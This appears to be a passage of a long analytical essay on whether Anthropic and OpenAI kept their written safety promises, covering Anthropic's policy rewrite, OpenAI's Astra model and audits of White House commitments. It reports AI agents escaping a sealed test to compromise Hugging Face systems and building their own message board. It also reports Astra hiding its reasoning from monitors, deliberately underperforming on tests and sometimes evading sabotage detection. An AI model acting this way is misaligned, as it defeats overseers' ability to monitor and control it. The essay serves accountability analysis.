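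Anthropic also kept a small part of its promise to pause, in an appendix about competitors. The two remaining duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a competitor only finds a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but need not delay.

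These conditions leave Anthropic free to continue in the situation people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it is clearly ahead.

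The additions are mostly about openness. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public but not "hard commitments". In risk reports, Anthropic must explain how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. If it continues largely because others would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve.

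A report needs review by outside experts only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge it. Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable, and its own officers, board or Trust decide whether the cuts are that extensive. In April, version 3.2 partly closed this gap by letting the Trust request a review at any time and veto the choice of reviewers.

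### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons on the day it published version 3.0. Its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, stronger models are already out.

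The second reason was that Anthropic had hoped crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but policy in Washington had moved towards competition and growth instead. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had concluded that meeting its top security standard, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

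The RAND example uses a somewhat higher standard than the old policy's minimum. For its highest threshold, the policy required at least protection against theft by states, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's lower standard, SL4, although Anthropic had warned that it might need more. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach even that minimum within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting Claude so heavily that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds in that time.

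Karnofsky argued that if declaring a threshold crossed may shut down the company's main work, the people who assess the model are under pressure to find that it hasn't crossed. They then spend their effort arguing about definitions instead of describing the danger. He thought reports would be more candid if they carried no automatic penalty, and that safety teams would achieve more with ambitious but achievable goals.

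He also denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main aim of such policies. He said the people who developed them wanted to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He did not expect any frontier company to pause for long because of one. If Anthropic paused alone, he argued, it would look deluded and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in the future, but he doubted that anyone could specify in advance when it would be right.

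The argument about honesty is a good one, but if Anthropic's assessors were under pressure to say that Claude lacked dangerous abilities, their past findings deserve less trust. The argument also supports having somebody else make the judgment, which Anthropic could have arranged while keeping the promise.

### What the critics say

Many people outside Anthropic had understood the promise as binding, and some say that employees encouraged this. One critic recalls more than a dozen private conversations in which staff told him that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not give in to temptation later. When he complained that Anthropic was breaking a vaguer promise not to push the frontier forward, he says, they replied that the RSP was the real commitment and that he should hold them to it. This account relies on his memory alone. He exempts Karnofsky, whose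 comments to him he describes as consistent throughout, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

Other critics say that people chose jobs and gave the company political support because of the promise. Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in this but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz said the rewrite abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, on the forum LessWrong, saying he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter there reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

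Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to favour it on balance. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because it was honest about what the company would do, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without copying the risk reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They also suggested promises that Anthropic could have made alone without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

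Anthropic could also have kept the clause until it needed to use it, which Karnofsky said would not obviously have been wrong. It would then have had to tell the government that a dangerous threshold had been crossed, that others were being careless and that it was going ahead anyway. That announcement might have frightened people into acting. Under version 3.0 Anthropic must still describe such a situation in a risk report, but few politicians will read one, and Anthropic will have less to explain because it has already said it won't necessarily stop.

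### Broken promise or planned revision?

The 2023 text supports Anthropic on one point, that the wording was open to change. It said the policy would "evolve over time" and that changes would need the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. Anthropic has since changed the policy openly, publishing each version and keeping the old ones online.

The text supports the critics on the kind of change readers should expect. Anthropic wrote that most updates would be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. The only substantial loosening it discussed was for an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments. It called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it also ruled out an excuse much like the later one. It would not count other companies' models as part of the background risk when judging how dangerous its own model was,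 because another company's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

In version 3.0, Anthropic relied on the danger that careless rivals would pull ahead, but conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", so there was no emergency of the kind described in 2023. However, Anthropic had only predicted that most updates would be incremental, and the text did not forbid a larger one. Anthropic stayed within its formal powers, but it did something it had led people not to expect.

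Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on which version of the policy counts. By 2026, an escape clause added in October 2024, in a footnote that few people noticed, had already made the pause depend on what others did for sixteen months. Much of the commitment's substance was therefore gone before anyone protested. On Atiyah's view of promising, which looks at what listeners could reasonably rely on, the critics still have a strong case, because Anthropic went on describing the RSP as a public commitment and did not correct those who took it to be unconditional. On Owens's view, what the company meant to take on matters more, and a policy that the company reserves the right to change is an odd sort of promise.

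Owens also thinks people who change their plans owe others a timely warning. Karnofsky, an adviser, began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and Anthropic repeated the old commitment in two further versions that spring. The company had not necessarily agreed with him by then, and persuading it may have taken most of the year. But the public learned of the change only on the day it took effect.

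### Had the condition for a pause been met?

It probably had not. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, required the company to restrict a model that crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold were missing.

The ASL-3 safeguards against weapons that an amateur could make with Claude's help were in place apart from the gap for contractors, and the remedy for that gap was to switch on the filters. Even a serious gap there would not have required Anthropic to stop training, because a footnote in version 2.2 allowed it to continue if its security against theft was good enough, even if it did not meet the standard for safe use.

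The next threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it said it had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. It had just published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that made much of this case. So crossing the threshold would probably not have forced a pause either.

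The higher thresholds were different because Anthropic had not defined the ASL-4 safeguards it would have needed if a model had crossed one. It would then have had to stop unless the escape clause applied. Anthropic said it was rewriting the policy before reaching those levels, so by its own account the condition had not been met when it withdrew the promise. Nobody outside the company made that assessment, and Karnofsky's argument about pressure on the assessors is a reason to treat it with some caution.

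### The policy since February 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. The policy did not require this. Anthropic had said in version 2.2 that it would consider phased releases for models with advanced hacking abilities, but it removed all references to cyber operations in version 3.0, two months before the Mythos release. The restricted release supports Karnofsky's view that a company's conduct depends more on the people inside it than on the text of its policy. Outsiders also could not have predicted the restriction from the policy.

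Anthropic first tested outside review by asking METR to examine the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, which the policy did not yet require. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, though that conclusion may still have been correct. The arrangement worked as intended, since Anthropic gave METR material that the public could not see and METR published its criticism.

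#### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic meanwhile had trouble defining the threshold for automated research, which now determines when a model counts as highly capable. Version 3.0 set it at the ability to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it again in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Under Anthropic (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

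Doubling the pace of AI progress is harder than it sounds, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily achieve that. Anthropic also decided that the second test would not be met if AI was doing much of the work but overall progress stayed level or slowed. This makes sense because the company wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but it has dropped the old threshold of a junior researcher without adding another that applies as early.

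Since April, the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause even when it isn't required to. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. In Owens's terms, this falls short of a decision because it only describes how the company expects to think.

#### The August report

On 14 August Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document in which it in effect argued that it could continue without a pause as long as it kept to its safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training that month. Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revealed an unreleased model, called only Model 2, that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It had no plans to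 release Model 2 to the public.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to its case on misalignment, including Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the flaws it knows about will probably do little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without anyone noticing. It thinks that if the last claim is wrong, its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument for continuing therefore depends heavily on how well people can tell what a model is like inside, and less on monitoring and other safeguards.

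On automated research, Anthropic again rated the risk as low and found that its models had not met the threshold. AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to a Benzinga article carried by Webull. Anthropic was less sure than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to the report, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had described the same problem in biology six months earlier. In both cases, Anthropic has to rely on judgment to decide whether a model has met the threshold.

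Critics of the rewrite can point to that, but its defenders can point to how much Anthropic disclosed, including the gap in its own filters. Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to. A company might well disclose less if admitting a failure would force it to pause.

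Anthropic has also met one of the roadmap's goals, by its own assessment. The goal was to build a system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic finished it in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

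#### A pause that the policy did not require

In November Anthropic said it had activated part of the RSP, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). At about the same time the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, attacked the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. This suggests that the activated part concerned automated research, but that is a guess. If it did, the policy calls for better security, closer monitoring and perhaps outside review. It requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its competitors are demonstrably safe. With OpenAI's best model roughly level with Claude, Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead.

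Anthropic delayed anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that besides putting off the training of its next model, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This is close to the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in February. No published rule required the pause, so Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

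## OpenAI's promise to halt, and the model that reached the threshold

OpenAI made a promise much like Anthropic's and did not withdraw it. In its Preparedness Framework, it promised to halt development of any model that became dangerous enough, until it had worked out what safeguards the model needed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra might have reached that point. It released Astra to the public less than four weeks later. Because the promise was in force throughout, Astra is the most direct test so far of whether a company will keep a written promise to halt.

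### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version that applied to Astra, covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical.

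A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger. In cybersecurity, it can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or automatically find and exploit useful software flaws. OpenAI may keep developing such a model under suitable security, but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

A Critical model poses a danger with no real precedent. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if it can, without human help, produce zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected, important real-world systems. Zero-day exploits are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

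OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified "safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", but no such standard existed. OpenAI described its controls for High models in a long appendix and left those for Critical models for later, a gap that the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework before it had one.

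OpenAI judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI did not invoke this provision in any of its announcements about Astra.

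### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk from Low to Critical on a four-level scale, both with and without safeguards. With safeguards, a model had to rate Medium or lower to be released and High or lower to be developed further. Work to make a model safer could continue at any rating. If a model rated Critical without safeguards, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that it would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

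| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits that make a model Critical | "Across all software projects" | In "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Autonomy that makes a model Critical | Surviving and copying itself, stealing its own weights, or doing AI research unaided | Fully automated AI research |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with four levels | No longer tracked |
| What happens at Critical | No further development unless safeguards bring the risk down to High | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
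| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a chosen point, if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testers for some models, when available and feasible |

The cybersecurity change tightened the policy by making the promise easier to trigger. Probably no model will ever break into all software, so a company could have relied on the 2023 wording for a very long time to avoid halting. Astra's published results include attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These resemble the 2023 description of High, which covered valuable exploits against "hardened targets". Under the old text, Astra might have counted as Critical only by the other criterion, devising novel attacks, which OpenAI left unchanged.

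OpenAI loosened the policy on autonomy. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", meaning that it could copy its own weights out of the company despite OpenAI's existing defences. In 2025 OpenAI removed self-exfiltration from the Critical definitions. It also moved survival and self-copying into new "research categories", which it studies but which do not trigger a halt, because it thought its account of how they could cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. These changes matter more since July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test. OpenAI has not reported that the models tried to take their own weights, but under the old policy it would have had to ask whether they could.

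The new definition of Critical self-improvement is unusually specific. A model qualifies if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3. METR found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026, which makes the threshold look close. This does not show that OpenAI has crossed it, since pretraining loss reflects only part of a model's ability. But OpenAI ought to explain publicly how it measures whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the required response is again a halt.

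### The missing category

The 2023 framework rated models by how persuasive they were. A Medium model was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. A High model matched what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a High model only after safeguards had brought it down to Medium.

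OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society at large. The company said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

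The argument about severe harm has some merit, since a manipulated election may kill nobody and has no obvious dollar cost. But the 2023 framework defined catastrophe in a fairly similar way and still included persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

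Fourteen months after OpenAI dropped the category, a team from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026). They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That is well above the old Medium level. In a mock scorecard in OpenAI's 2023 framework, one piece of evidence for a Medium rating was that the model's appeals did not raise significantly more for charity than human-written ones.

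The study does not show that a model had reached High, because the 2023 thresholds for High and Critical required more than beating human experts. A debate champion cannot sway a whole country, and persuading someone to donate is much easier than persuading almost anyone to harm themselves. This means OpenAI withdrew its 2023 promise on persuasion before the promise was tested. The public lost a running assessment, because OpenAI would have had to keep rating its models on this scale as they improved.

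OpenAI has since returned to part of the subject in response to regulation. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. The document lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but that framework, which contains the promise to halt, does not cover manipulation.

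### A dispute at the High level

OpenAI's models quickly became good at hacking. In the "capture the flag" contests that security professionals use for practice, they solved 27 percent of the challenges in August 2025 and 76 percent in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. The company began planning as though each new model might reach High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

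The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from doing harm on its own initiative, rather than at the direction of a malicious user. If the allegation was right, OpenAI had also broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

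OpenAI replied that it had complied. It told Fortune that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no definitive test for this autonomy, but said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it in substitute tests and that its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model lacked it.

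The text better supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI listed safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" in the column of requirements for High cyber models, and made no exception there for models that lack autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI describes the risk. Readers who want to know what the company must do will naturally look to the requirements.

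The ambiguity predates the dispute, however. Ten months earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had summarised the same passage as requiring misalignment safeguards "probably". OpenAI's reading also makes practical sense, since a model that can't stay on task for more than a few steps is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The condition was met because OpenAI chose to treat the model as High. Whether OpenAI then took the precautions it had promised depends on how the passage is read, which it could have settled by correcting one line of the framework before the release.

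### The Hugging Face incident

Five months later, other OpenAI models did act for long periods without direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when some of them got out of the sealed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that researchers later discovered the agents had also built their own message board. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the laboratories were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought.

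Astra was not involved in the incident. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented it. This reveals a weakness in the policy, because for High models the framework concentrates on what must be in place before release, and the incident happened during research inside the company. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had not been monitoring all the training and test runs in which models used tools.

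OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety concerns.

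Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes during internal testing, according to Axios. The UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests, all but a few of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic nevertheless responded to OpenAI's pause by saying its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own report of an escape.

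### Astra reaches Critical

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it was tightening security around its stronger models, for example by isolating test environments, restricting network access and encrypting the weights. It also said it would pause internal work involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

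In 2023 OpenAI had imagined having much more notice. In one example scenario from its first framework, the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training is finished. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has safeguards, and an outside auditor confirms that they are good enough, if a qualified one can be found. In August 2026, however, OpenAI learned of the problem from tests on a model it had already built and was preparing to launch.

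On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause, which had already ended, and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other tasks were also on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and safety research was to move first. On 28 August the company restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

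Because OpenAI announced several pauses within a few weeks, it is easy to credit the framework with all of them.

| What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the July incident, with work resuming case by case | The incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The incident |
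| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | From 7 August until each task met them | The finding that Critical could not be ruled out |
| The large training run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Both, as far as OpenAI has explained |

The two-week pause that got the headlines was not the halt that the framework required. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused this training after the incident to harden its training systems. The framework has no rule for responding to such an incident. In August the company had been less clear about the cause. It named both the incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Only the restrictions on Astra that began on 7 August clearly followed from the framework.

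It was also unclear who was doing the assessing. In 2023 OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to test its models and forecast their risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded this team in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI disbanded the team a few weeks before the most important decision the framework had yet required.

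### Costs and test results

OpenAI published more about the burden of its security measures than companies usually do. Its new monitoring system checks models' internal activity, reasoning and actions for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that the system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely. It wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum or the number of days lost.

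The evidence that Astra was dangerous is fairly strong. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With experts supervising, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

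OpenAI's evidence that Astra was safe to release came mostly from comparisons with Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking help when testers tried to trick it | 59 percent | 91.5 percent |
| Tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56 percent of tests | Never |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks | – | About half as often as Sol |

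Astra's result on the second test is encouraging because the test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with the product safeguards off. The refusal rate is less encouraging, since about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI therefore also relies on separate filters and on watching for suspicious accounts. It initially gave the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and later to approved defenders.

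The most worrying result concerns OpenAI's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke rules less often than Sol overall. But if a model can hide its reasoning, good test results are less reassuring, and one of the main safeguards that OpenAI had just spent so much on is weaker.

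### Did OpenAI halt?

Read strictly, "halt further development" means stopping all development of the model. Mowshowitz read the Critical level this way in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, paraphrasing it as "do not train further" and adding that OpenAI should ideally return to an earlier version of the model or, if necessary, delete it. OpenAI partly kept its promise, but it did not stop all development. On 18 August, some of Astra's training was still running because it met the new security requirements.

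The company's own description had softened by then. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the first report of the finding, said that OpenAI would "slow down development" of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, though the framework used the word "halt".

Read literally, the promise requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described new security requirements on the same day it announced the finding, and it stopped the work that did not meet them. If those requirements count as the standard, the halt could end almost as soon as it began, and OpenAI kept its promise. But OpenAI never published a document that it called the Critical standard. On 18 August it was still describing requirements that it had defined "over the subsequent weeks" after the July incident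 and had only started to put in place. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the standard was complete when work on Astra continued.

The literal reading also makes the promise weak, because a company can specify a safeguard in an afternoon and take months to build it. OpenAI partly closed this gap elsewhere in the framework by requiring that a Critical model's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks during development. The strict reading, however, would stop even the work that makes a model safer, which OpenAI had explicitly allowed in 2023. Perhaps the most sensible reading is that people should work on a Critical model only behind safeguards that are already running. OpenAI came fairly close to doing this after 7 August, as far as its own account can be trusted.

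It also matters when the condition was met. OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical only on 1 September, in the same announcement that cleared it for release. If the promise applied only from that day, there was never anything to halt, and a company could always avoid a halt by delaying the rating until its safeguards were ready. To its credit, OpenAI began restricting work on Astra earlier, when it could no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic had activated its own safeguards at the same stage the year before.

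Even without its promise to halt, OpenAI would probably have improved security and paused in some way after the July incident. But one measure can be traced to the framework. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring whenever its strongest models used tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. On 7 August, because it had found that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The finding also gave OpenAI a reason to announce publicly, before the launch, that its next product might be dangerous, which few companies would do for commercial reasons alone.

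OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the finding. Without knowing the planned launch date, nobody outside the company can say how much of that time was delay. Axios wrote during this period that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

### The framework since Astra

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. Its September announcement still used the April 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI had predicted this update rather than promised it. Had it written the Critical standard in advance, however, outsiders could have compared Astra's safeguards with it. Instead, the company worked out the requirements when it already had a model that needed to meet them. OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, which it may have done without changing the text.

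On 18 August the company said that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that it was working on a framework to codify its practices. It called full safety cases an aspiration. Such a rule would address the weakness that the July incident exposed, since a company would have to document a model's safety while still training it.

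No new version of the Preparedness Framework had appeared by early November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November, none of them a revised framework. They include revised rules for model behaviour, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and the launch on 5 November of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. The April 2025 text therefore still seems to apply. Under it, if a model reaches Critical in biology or self-improvement, OpenAI will again have to halt until it has specified a standard that the public has never seen.

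## Audits that score many companies' promises at once

Astra is one model at one company, and people who pick cases by hand tend to pick dramatic ones. Several groups have instead taken a list of promises and checked many companies against it, using the same questions for each, so they also count the dull promises and the kept ones that news coverage tends to miss.

### The White House commitments

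In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what their models can and cannot do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all sixteen companies. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting a phrase from the original text. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a zero where they found no adequate document. The two agreed on 76 percent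 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average company scored about 52 percent. OpenAI came top with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. All sixteen had published something about their models' abilities, which they would do anyway to sell them. Protecting weights went worst, with an average of 17 percent and a zero for eleven companies. (The paper's results section has 22.9 percent, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

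A zero here means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. They acknowledged that a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. Some of the sixteen companies also hardly develop models. The highest average, 92 percent for watermarking, overstates the industry's performance because half of the companies make no audio or image models and got full marks for having nothing to label.

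The scoring also left out a condition in the commitments. In July 2023 the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and in September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, whether or not it met this condition. This probably makes little difference for OpenAI, but a company that mostly builds on other people's models may never have had one that the commitments covered.

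### How weighting changes a score

Each of the 30 indicators is worth the same, so a commitment with more indicators counts for more of the score. Public reporting has seven, protecting weights has three, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two. Two hypothetical companies that each miss five indicators would get the same score, even if one misses all five indicators for protecting weights and rewarding outside reports, while the other misses five of the seven for public reporting.

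| Weighting | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
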